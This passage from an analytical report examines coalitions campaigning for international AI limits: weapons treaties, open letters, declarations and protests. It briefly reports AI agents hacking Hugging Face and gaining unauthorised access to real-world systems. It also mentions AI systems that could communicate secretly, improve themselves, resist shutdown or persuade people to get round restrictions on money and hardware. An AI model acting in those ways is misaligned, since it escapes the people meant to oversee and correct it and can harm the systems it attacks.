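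The campaign does have a lot of support elsewhere. JURIST reports that the campaign counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* doesn't mention that some of these states were only open to negotiating. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records an even larger majority in the General Assembly, but a government can vote for a resolution without promising to sign a treaty. Still, 98 is almost four times the number of states that supported Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions before Norway took over.

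*A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, published in World Politics Review, points out that opponents of landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas the killer-robot campaign stayed for two review cycles over ten years. The article gives several reasons for this, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted meetings. A lack of leadership was probably another reason. In 2020 neither Canada nor Norway, which had led the earlier breakaways, was offering to do so again, and only 30 of the CCW's members then supported a ban.

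The subject is also harder to turn into a simple prohibition. A landmine is an object that an inspector can hold, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire on Monday might need none on Tuesday, after a software update, and look exactly the same. There were few photographs of victims to show in the early years, and an autonomous weapon does not leave a characteristic injury. The campaign responded by asking for a positive duty to keep humans in control as well as for prohibitions. That fits the technology better, but it gives diplomats more to argue about. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that writing such a duty into law is difficult within the CCW and still considers it feasible. (Sauer belongs to an organisation that co-founded the campaign.)

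Løvold thinks states that are serious about the danger must now go elsewhere. Rauf is more cautious, and told Deen that a breakaway would depend on what the next two years of talks produce and whether the majority had the will to move. The campaigners know that conditions have become harder for all of them. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic based on the experience of several global campaigns, explains how campaigners can adapt their messages, partnerships and tactics without giving up their principles.

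If friendly states do leave the talks, they could probably produce a treaty fairly quickly, but it would not bind the United States or Russia, two of the countries whose weapons Stop Killer Robots most wants to restrain. After thirteen years of unity, the campaign has to choose between a treaty without those countries and talks that they can block.

### Studies with many cases

A few famous campaigns could mislead, because historians write more about coalitions that won. Evidence from larger samples is mixed. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and found that those that split into factions won less often than those that stayed together. This is the best-known evidence that infighting does damage. But Gamson counted splits within single organisations, while the AI movement is divided mostly between organisations that were always separate.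 Factions may also form because a group is losing.

Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and disputed the importance of organisation altogether. He excluded groups that wanted to replace their opponents, as revolutionaries do, and found that the timing of the other groups' success had more to do with national crises than with how they were organised. This sounds much like the autumn of 2026, when governments acted after AI agents had hacked another company. An organised movement may still influence how a government responds to a crisis, but that is a smaller role than causing the change.

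Junk's research on European lobbying suggests that the right kind of coalition depends on how prominent the issue is. The weapons campaigns fit her results fairly well. A small circle of experts was enough to get blinding lasers banned, an issue few voters had heard of, while the campaign against landmines, a much more public cause, brought together doctors, aid workers and human rights lawyers. But a broad coalition can still fail on a subject that attracts attention, as Stop Killer Robots shows.

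The most surprising results come from research on movements for self-determination, such as separatists who want independence or a regional parliament. *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (Cunningham, 2011) found that states made concessions to divided movements at a much higher rate than to united ones, although one might expect states to ignore divided movements or play their factions off against each other without conceding anything. The rate also rose with the degree of division. Concessions to united movements, however, seemed to do more to settle the dispute. States apparently use concessions both to bargain and to end the bargaining.

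This conflicts with the simplest version of the fragmentation thesis. Governments have given the AI movement quite a lot, including testing institutes, disclosure rules and a UN panel. These resemble the partial concessions that Cunningham describes, because they satisfy some advocates without settling whether anyone may build superintelligence. A government that gives insiders an expert institute may find it easier to ignore people who want a ban.

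In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Cunningham (2013) later found that more divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. Cunningham's explanation is that a state struggles to learn what a divided movement would accept, and cannot trust one faction to keep the others to a deal. A minister could have the same difficulty with AI campaigners. If a treaty created licences for advanced AI, the groups that asked for licensing might be content while those that want a ban kept up the pressure, so agreeing would bring the minister little relief.

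The analogy to AI advocacy is limited because separatists bargain with one government, often control territory, and can threaten violence. It is also uncertain whether division leads to concessions or results from them, since a concession can split a movement between members who accept it and members who want more. The distinction between winning concessions and settling a dispute is still useful for AI. Fragmented advocates may be good at winning small gains but bad at securing a lasting limit, such as a treaty that caps AI capability.

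### Where AI differs

Very few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, and most of them are in the United States or China. This makes AI more like nuclear weapons than landmines. If a hundred other countries banned superintelligence, the main developers could carry on, just as the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons. But having so few developers would also make an agreement simpler if the American and Chinese governments wanted one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty needed only two signatures, whereas the landmine treaty needed dozens to have much effect.

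Landmines were cheap, and no major industry depended on them. AI has enormous commercial value, and people use the same underlying systems for medicine, programming and homework. An AI treaty would therefore have to separate the development it forbids from the large amount that governments want to encourage. A ban on superintelligence would need far more definition than a ban on landmines, and developers with money at stake would contest every clause. Defining autonomous weapons took years of argument, even though those weapons have far fewer civilian uses.

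The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful comparison because it restricted a profitable product that relatively few companies made. It limited ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, and much of the expected harm, such as additional skin cancers, was still to come. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, although some campaigners argue that specialised systems would provide most of the benefits.

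Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team on AI governance at Arcadia Impact, draws practical lessons from that treaty. Scientists gave governments specific quantities to measure, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Schwab contrasts this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which a country could leave without penalty. For AI, Schwab suggests binding capability thresholds above which deploying a system would require permission, and limits on market access for countries outside the agreement. Schwab concedes that fast progress makes thresholds hard to set. Schwab also suggests taking proposals through networks that climate groups and others have built over decades, since the AI movement's own coalition-building has been "left wanting". That would save time, but climate groups have their own causes and may not want to use their influence on AI.

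The remaining difference is the timing of the harm. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, but there are no victims of superintelligence to meet. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can act before a weapon causes mass injuries, but people already understood and feared blindness, and losing control of AI is much harder to picture. The hacking of Hugging Face gave campaigners a real incident to cite, but it injured nobody, and many governments responded by calling for testing. A worse incident might persuade them to negotiate a treaty, but by then the systems it would prohibit might already exist.

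## Open letters that asked for international limits

Landmine campaigners could ask governments for one simple prohibition. AI campaigners have looked for an equivalent mostly by publishing open letters, the easiest kind of coalition to form. Organisers write a text, people and groups sign it, and none of them has to share money, staff or a strategy afterwards. The wording is the hard part, because a precise demand makes clear what a government should do, but every detail gives some possible supporter a reason not to sign.

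Four letters published between 2023 and 2025 dealt with this problem in different ways.

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Main omission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people | A way to check compliance | No major lab paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Several hundred experts and executives | Any policy | Politicians quoted it |
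| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | The lines | No agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people | Who would impose the ban, and when | No ban |

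Only the Global Call asked governments to reach an agreement with one another. The pause letter addressed AI labs first and governments second, and the other two letters did not specify who should act.

### A pause for six months

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much computing power it had used, so outsiders had no simple way to tell whether another system was more powerful. The letter also asked for independent audits, new regulators, liability for harm, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, refused to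 sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the biases, energy use and misleading fluency of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply within days. They objected to the letter's talk of "human-competitive intelligence", because their paper had warned against seeing a mind in such systems. They also thought the letter ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands.

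The two sides still wanted some of the same things. Bender and colleagues endorsed watermarking and asked for laws requiring companies to document their training data and models. The letter could easily have included that requirement. But it also asked whether people should risk creating minds that might outnumber and replace them, and nobody who considered such fears a distraction could comfortably sign it. An incompletely theorized agreement would have left that question out. Bender and colleagues might still have refused, since they wanted rules for companies more than a pause.

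No major lab stopped. In May, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company. The letter received heavy press coverage, but ChatGPT had come out only four months before it, and politicians would probably have become more interested in AI that spring even without the letter.

### One sentence about extinction

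The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach on 30 May 2023 with a 22-word statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no measures. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, although none of them had signed the pause letter.

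The statement clearly affected what politicians said, but its effect on what they did is less certain. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit five months after the statement, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had discussed "existential threats" with the same three executives six days before it was published.

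The statement proposed no policy, so its signatories could later oppose one another without contradicting it. An executive could sign it and then build more powerful models, arguing that a careful company should be the first to build them.

### How the organisers built the Red Lines call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had three organisers: CeSIA, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the meeting marking the UN's 80th anniversary. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, and another 20 organisations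 were partners. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that the call's supporters would find it hard to turn words into action.

The text lists a range of risks broad enough to concern almost everyone, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It warns that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI. It calls on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

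The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations as signatories. They include both PauseAI and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which trains the kind of model that PauseAI wants to stop. The Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, as did groups that work on child safety, peace and online hate. Some of the organisers had expected to finish the call within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, but they needed seven months.

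The organisers deliberately left out two things, one of which was the word "extinction". They hesitated over it for some time, then concluded that it would have stopped most of the former leaders and the organisations from signing. Instead they wrote about losing "meaningful human control", which they regard as a step that would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had told them that policymakers would find this more concrete.

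The choice looks sensible given the British trial in which the risk of extinction motivated people least, but it disappointed some supporters. One worried that leaving superintelligence out of the examples of red lines would make the subject seem less serious. The organisers answered that a line against AI systems improving themselves would catch superintelligence early. The supporter was not convinced, because AI already writes code and helps with training at the leading labs. If the line covered only fully autonomous improvement, a lab could comply by having a person approve whatever the AI decided.

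The letter also did not specify the red lines themselves. The organisers gave examples in a Q&A on the website but explained that the campaign did not endorse any particular one. Some examples would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would prohibit certain systems, such as any AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

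### The dispute over unspecified lines

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with safety researchers, found no red line in the call. Habryka compared it to a demand for governance that is "good and high-quality", which nobody would oppose and nobody could carry out. A red line should be a clear threshold that triggers drastic action, and the call's examples did not set one. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and models are gradually getting better at copying themselves, with no obvious point at which to stop them.

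Habryka invented three more lines, which would prohibit AI that threatens many people's jobs, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI that takes water from towns with shortages. Habryka considered all three terrible policies but could not see how the campaign's definition excluded them. The organisers must therefore have had a narrower set of policies in mind than the text described. Habryka expected conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had supported very different things.

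Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, replied that including a specific line would probably have ended the project. Even the core team could not agree on the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would have done more harm than good. Segerie said the details had to come from a negotiation, but denied that the call was generic, because it asked for an international agreement, prohibitions instead of more testing, and enforcement, all by a fixed date.

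Segerie argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. Regulators of aircraft or nuclear plants might accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That figure could be ten times higher or lower, but enforcing some limit matters more than the exact number. A treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to update the numbers. Segerie cited OpenAI's safety framework as an example. Under this framework, OpenAI would halt development if AI made it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. The halt would last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

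Segerie is right that a threshold does not have to exist in nature. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flight and accident data, and nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of losing control of an AI. OpenAI's threshold avoids that problem by using something a company can measure. But if the call had included it, some people who signed because of surveillance or child safety might have wondered how it related to their concerns.

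Other supporters saw the openness as an advantage. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps civil society groups use AI, described the examples as guidance for talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers have also made the examples more specific and expanded the list from eight to ten, adding entries on children and on superhuman persuasion. The entry on cyberattacks now covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

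### Turning risks into thresholds

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch. They report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the organisers helped to run the meetings and had already published examples covering most of these areas, so the results were not fully independent. It is also much easier to agree on areas of risk than on what limits to set.

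The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a December 2025 workshop in London where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks nobody should permit. On loss of control, they considered banning secret communication between AI systems and banning systems that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without human involvement. They also considered denying advanced models access to large sums of money or to the hardware that runs them. The Future Society notes that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

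The participants then found problems with their own proposals. Self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any limit on it would be technically and politically contentious. A capable model might get around restrictions on money and hardware by persuading a person to help. They could not easily define how much influence over someone's beliefs counts as manipulation. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others thought broad bans could violate children's right to free expression. The participants also thought any universal line on loss of control would first require cooperation between the United States and China.

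These disagreements support Habryka's complaint that choosing the lines is the difficult part, and Segerie's decision to postpone that choice. 76 invited experts could not agree on the lines in an afternoon, and 200 signatories would not have managed it by email either.

### What governments did before the deadline

The call asks for an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers hoped only that by then a General Assembly resolution would invite states to negotiate or a group of ministers would launch negotiations, and neither has happened.

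The first opportunity was the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the organisers wanted states to endorse some initial red lines. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the summit's declaration, more than any other word except "AI". Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration, said it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In the same period, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all spoke in favour of some form of international coordination, and Amodei thought a global treaty that China would sign was possible. In a public appeal, 145 professors in Germany also asked for binding rules and red lines.

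In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments that host AI companies to agree on red lines and establish independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). His support is useful publicity, but only states can negotiate a treaty.

The appeal that Finland and Norway launched two weeks later is the closest that governments have come. The text published by Finland's president asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Red lines would need a similar institution, but they are meant to prohibit crossing a threshold, while the appeal proposes only that states meet when one is crossed. The appeal does not use the term "red lines" or mention the Global Call. Stanciuc noted that the first signatories did not include the United States,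 China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The Paris Call in November moved further away from fixed limits. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists the initiatives it built on, including the companies' promises in Seoul and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but not the Global Call. Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, had signed the Global Call and signed the Paris Call on behalf of another organisation. Later that month, Xinhua reported that Guterres had set a one-year target for a risk framework. That target date falls almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

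The campaign lists no government as a supporter or sponsor. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, its deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

The campaign's website gives a more hopeful account of its first year. It names Premier Li Qiang of China, Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis as leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis had asked for a treaty, but he died five months before the campaign began. Vance's inclusion is hard to reconcile with his government's position. Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his General Assembly speech in September 2026, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

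The US government has also objected to particular red lines. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift restrictions on the military use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, from a $200 million contract. The campaign includes both subjects among its examples of lines that "can command broad international consensus". More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own companies to keep the same limits. It asked for far less than the Global Call, but its two limits were specific, and the companies could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

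The campaign's best example of an existing limit is the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. The major powers had also accepted limits on blinding lasers, which they could easily do without.

The Global Call might have found a sponsor if its demand had been more specific. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that six governments cosponsored in September. Ministers and UN officials there asked states to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons at the November review conference. This request specified the weapon, legal form, venue and month, so the governments knew what they were supporting. The conference still refused,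 which suggests that a more precise Global Call would have been easier for friendly states to adopt but no more acceptable to the United States.

### A ban on superintelligence

One month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It does not explain who would decide that scientists agreed or how public support would be measured. It also does not mention a treaty or set a deadline, so the Global Call is more precise in those respects.

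Because the letter named its target, no chief executive of an American frontier company signed it. But the institute gained supporters whom other letters had not attracted, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Hinton and Bengio signed both texts. The letter has many more signatures than the Global Call, partly because anyone could sign it, while the Global Call's organisers review each signatory and accept only people and groups "of significant standing or achievement".

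A precise demand changes who joins a coalition but does not necessarily make it smaller. The institute lost executives and gained conservatives, celebrities and tens of thousands of ordinary people. That change may help a group that wants to put pressure on politicians but hurt one that hopes companies will help write the rules. No government has adopted the ban, and campaigners have since tried to build more lasting alliances through the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Team Human pledge.

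### What signatures can prove

The signatures on an open letter prove that the signatories accepted its wording on a certain date, which is some evidence against the claim that advocates are too divided to agree on anything. PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported the same request for binding limits, which would have been hard to predict from the quarrels of 2023. Anthony Aguirre went further, telling a meeting at the UN that the Global Call represented "a very strong consensus", as Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reported. The signatures do show a consensus that red lines should exist, but nobody has asked PauseAI and Pachocki to accept the same article in a treaty, so it is not known whether they would.

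Segerie mentioned about 300 media reports on the Global Call and thought these worthwhile even if no policy followed. Publicity is easy to count, but a letter's effect on governments is much harder to isolate because letters tend to appear when something has already alarmed people. For example, in the months before the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that they could be close to automating AI research. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, they feared that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them.

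The Finnish and Norwegian text mentions AI systems that gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and adds that "leading scientists and executives" are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. That wording is much closer to the July letter than to the Global Call. The similarity is reasonable evidence that governments notice letters, especially from people who build the technology, but it does not show whether the leaders would have acted without the hacking.

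The Global Call's organisers name seven countries whose representatives attended its workshops: Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan and Singapore. Canada, Denmark and Singapore were among the 20 countries whose leaders backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal when it was published. Three out of seven is a much higher rate than 20 out of the UN's 193 members, but the workshops may not explain the difference. Officials who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably come from governments that already worry about AI, and those governments might have signed without the workshops.

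## Broad alliances and mass campaigning

People who sign an open letter don't commit to any further work. During 2026, campaigners tried to build more durable support by recruiting churches, unions and parents' groups as partners and by organizing street protests. Many of these alliances focus on national laws, and only a few call for an international agreement.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

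On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a group of very different organisations had written at several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the declaration's supporters. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed it, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had also endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The declaration's website lists 42 organisations, with PauseAI and ControlAI alongside Common Cause, which works on elections, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

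AI Now Institute co-founder Meredith Whittaker also endorsed the declaration, but neither AI Now nor Timnit Gebru's institute is among the 42. The declaration therefore unites people across American party lines more convincingly than across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

The text has 33 principles, so nearly every member can find its own cause there. The principles would deny AI systems legal personhood and require companies to label bots, and executives could face criminal charges for certain egregious harms. *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a page where the campaign group Ekō collects signatures, includes the principles closest to the safety movement's concerns. They would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, the same two conditions as in the 2025 statement. They would also forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves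 autonomously or resist shutdown.

A teachers' union has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which few people would have expected in 2023. But the ban is one of 33 principles it endorsed, so the union can honour its endorsement by campaigning on any of the others, and its members probably care more about AI in classrooms. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, yet none of the seven principles on keeping humans in charge mentions a treaty.

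The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states elected a senator that November, and the Senate must approve any treaty. Ekō is collecting signatures for the Future of Life Institute's declaration and promises to deliver them to policymakers and company executives. Its page, *The Human Statement*, had 340,000 signatures in September 2026, against a target of one million. The page asks people to agree that powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control, and only links to the full list of principles. Policymakers will learn from the signatures that many people want control over AI, but not how many of them would support a ban on superintelligence.

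### A coalition with its own staff

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body with a similar name and some of the same members. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. The businessman Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, started the coalition with Anthony Aguirre and three others. It has a chief executive and an executive director, and its members include the Atlantic Council, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and AI Safety Asia. Most members are policy and research organisations, so the coalition looks more like an alliance of insiders than a mass movement.

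The coalition may ease the funding problem that the director of the Center for AI Policy faced, because funders who help set a joint strategy can also pay for it. The coalition's steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, a large philanthropic funder, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

Two of the coalition's five programmes could contribute to a treaty. One coordinates policy work at state, federal and international level, and the other helps middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) agree on a strategy. The other three deal with campaign messages, markets and the design of alternative AI systems. The coalition does not list a treaty among the five. It describes its goal as AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", words that its members could easily understand differently, as in Critch's conflationary alliances.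 It is less than three months old, so it has had little time to show results.

### Team Human's demand for a global slowdown

Team Human asks for an international agreement more directly. Its two-sentence pledge calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced Team Human as a public movement. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

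Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* explains how a slowdown might work. Governments would track the specialised chips that developers need, much as they track nuclear materials, and restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would slow down together. A new international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would check compliance.

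The campaign recruits through YouTube. Its supporters include Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, which has nearly 26 million. The campaign says that the creators who have signed have more than 300 million subscribers, but that total counts people once for each channel they follow, and subscribers may not agree with the creators about AI. The creators signed for different reasons. One mentioned the hacking of Hugging Face, another misinformation and a third the environment. Signing together for different reasons is close to the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommended.

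The request is still vague, because "slowdown" could mean anything from a modest delay between models to a halt lasting decades. The campaign's plan also endorses the ban on superintelligence proposed in the 2025 statement, which goes well beyond the pledge. Someone who wants six more months of testing could sign the pledge but oppose the plan.

The campaign cites a September 2026 poll in which 68 per cent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. On 29 September President Trump instead published an accord with voluntary commitments on safety practices, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

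### Marches, walkouts and local groups

PauseAI has always welcomed people with any reason to worry about AI, but for years few came. Only two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) reported that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, attributed the surge to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. News of AI agents hacking companies had also alarmed people. These events mattered more than the open invitation, although PauseAI did give the newly worried a group to join.

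In November PauseAI UK marched through London to demand a pause. Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people joined a different march there. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) names the organisers as the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* objects to surveillance, stolen copyright, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation. It invited every organisation concerned about AI. London therefore had two campaigns, both open to everyone, marching separately for different demands. This fits the definition of fragmentation in the first part of the claim, though two marches can also attract more press coverage than one.

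American groups coordinated better on 20 October, when activists in 50 cities and college campuses held a walkout. The organiser, Irreplaceable, is a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the safety group Stop the AI Race. This alliance and the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration are both broad, but they overlap little. Only three of the 18 partners (Evitable, Public Citizen and UltraViolet) are among the declaration's 42 organisations.

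Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop building nuclear weapons. The 2026 walkout, by contrast, sought national law. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules.

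A march in Paris on 14 November had a more suitable target for a treaty campaign, the leaders of the United States and China. Stop the AI Race and Pause IA, PauseAI's French counterpart, helped to organise it, and organisers planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the Paris route ran from the American embassy past the Chinese one, and the marchers would ask both leaders for an agreement to end the AI arms race. Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in China a few days later.

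AI protests have been small compared with those of other movements. The table gives journalists' estimates of turnout, including those in Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

| Protest in 2026 | Demand | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race at Anthropic, San Francisco, March | Companies agree to pause if all the others do | A few dozen to about 200 | Transformer |
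| Stop the AI Race at a technology conference, San Francisco, 17 September | End the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Irreplaceable at OpenAI, San Francisco, 20 October | Freeze AI development | About two dozen | KQED |
| PauseAI UK, London, 21 November | Pause advanced AI | About 1,000 | Mills |
| | | Hundreds | Anadolu |
| Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London, 5 December | Regulate AI and stop the expansion of data centres | Hundreds | Mills |

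Supporters of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), plan a march on Washington against superintelligence. At one point in 2026, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to going. The institute's statement against superintelligence has a hundred times as many signatures, but signing a statement takes less effort than attending a march.

Other activists have started with their own city. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which began in 2026, brings together the effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. It wants a bilateral treaty on AI. A group of this size might get the attention of Pennsylvania's two senators, but a treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, so campaigners would have to win over senators from at least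 34 states.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

Different kinds of groups won their clearest joint victory before any of these alliances existed. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians and AI safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions, then abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

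Leicht credits the ban's defeat to popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as Bannon and Blackburn. He adds that PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. The safety movement was therefore part of the winning side but did not lead it.

The alliance was also weaker than the margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Many of the 99 senators who voted for removal probably thought the ban was lost and saw no reason to go on record defending it.

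Blocking a law is much easier than making a treaty. The attorneys general wanted to keep their powers, child-safety groups wanted to keep state protections for children, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations. Deleting one provision satisfied them all without requiring them to agree on a replacement. A treaty would require them to accept the same definitions, limits and inspectors. Some who fought to keep power with the states might object strongly to giving any of it to an international body.

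The procedure is also less favourable to campaigners who want a treaty. When Congress fails to agree on a new law, the old rules remain, which was what opponents of the ban wanted, but the same deadlock would block a treaty. A president must also negotiate the treaty and submit it before the Senate can vote on ratification, and Trump has rejected international control of AI.

The victory was incomplete even as a defence of state AI laws, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The vote is good evidence that populists, unions and safety groups can stop something together, but they have not yet had comparable success in writing rules.

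### Leicht's case against a movement

Two months after the vote, Leicht argued that safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. He thought a movement would damage the two advantages they already had, experts' credibility and genuine public support for regulation.

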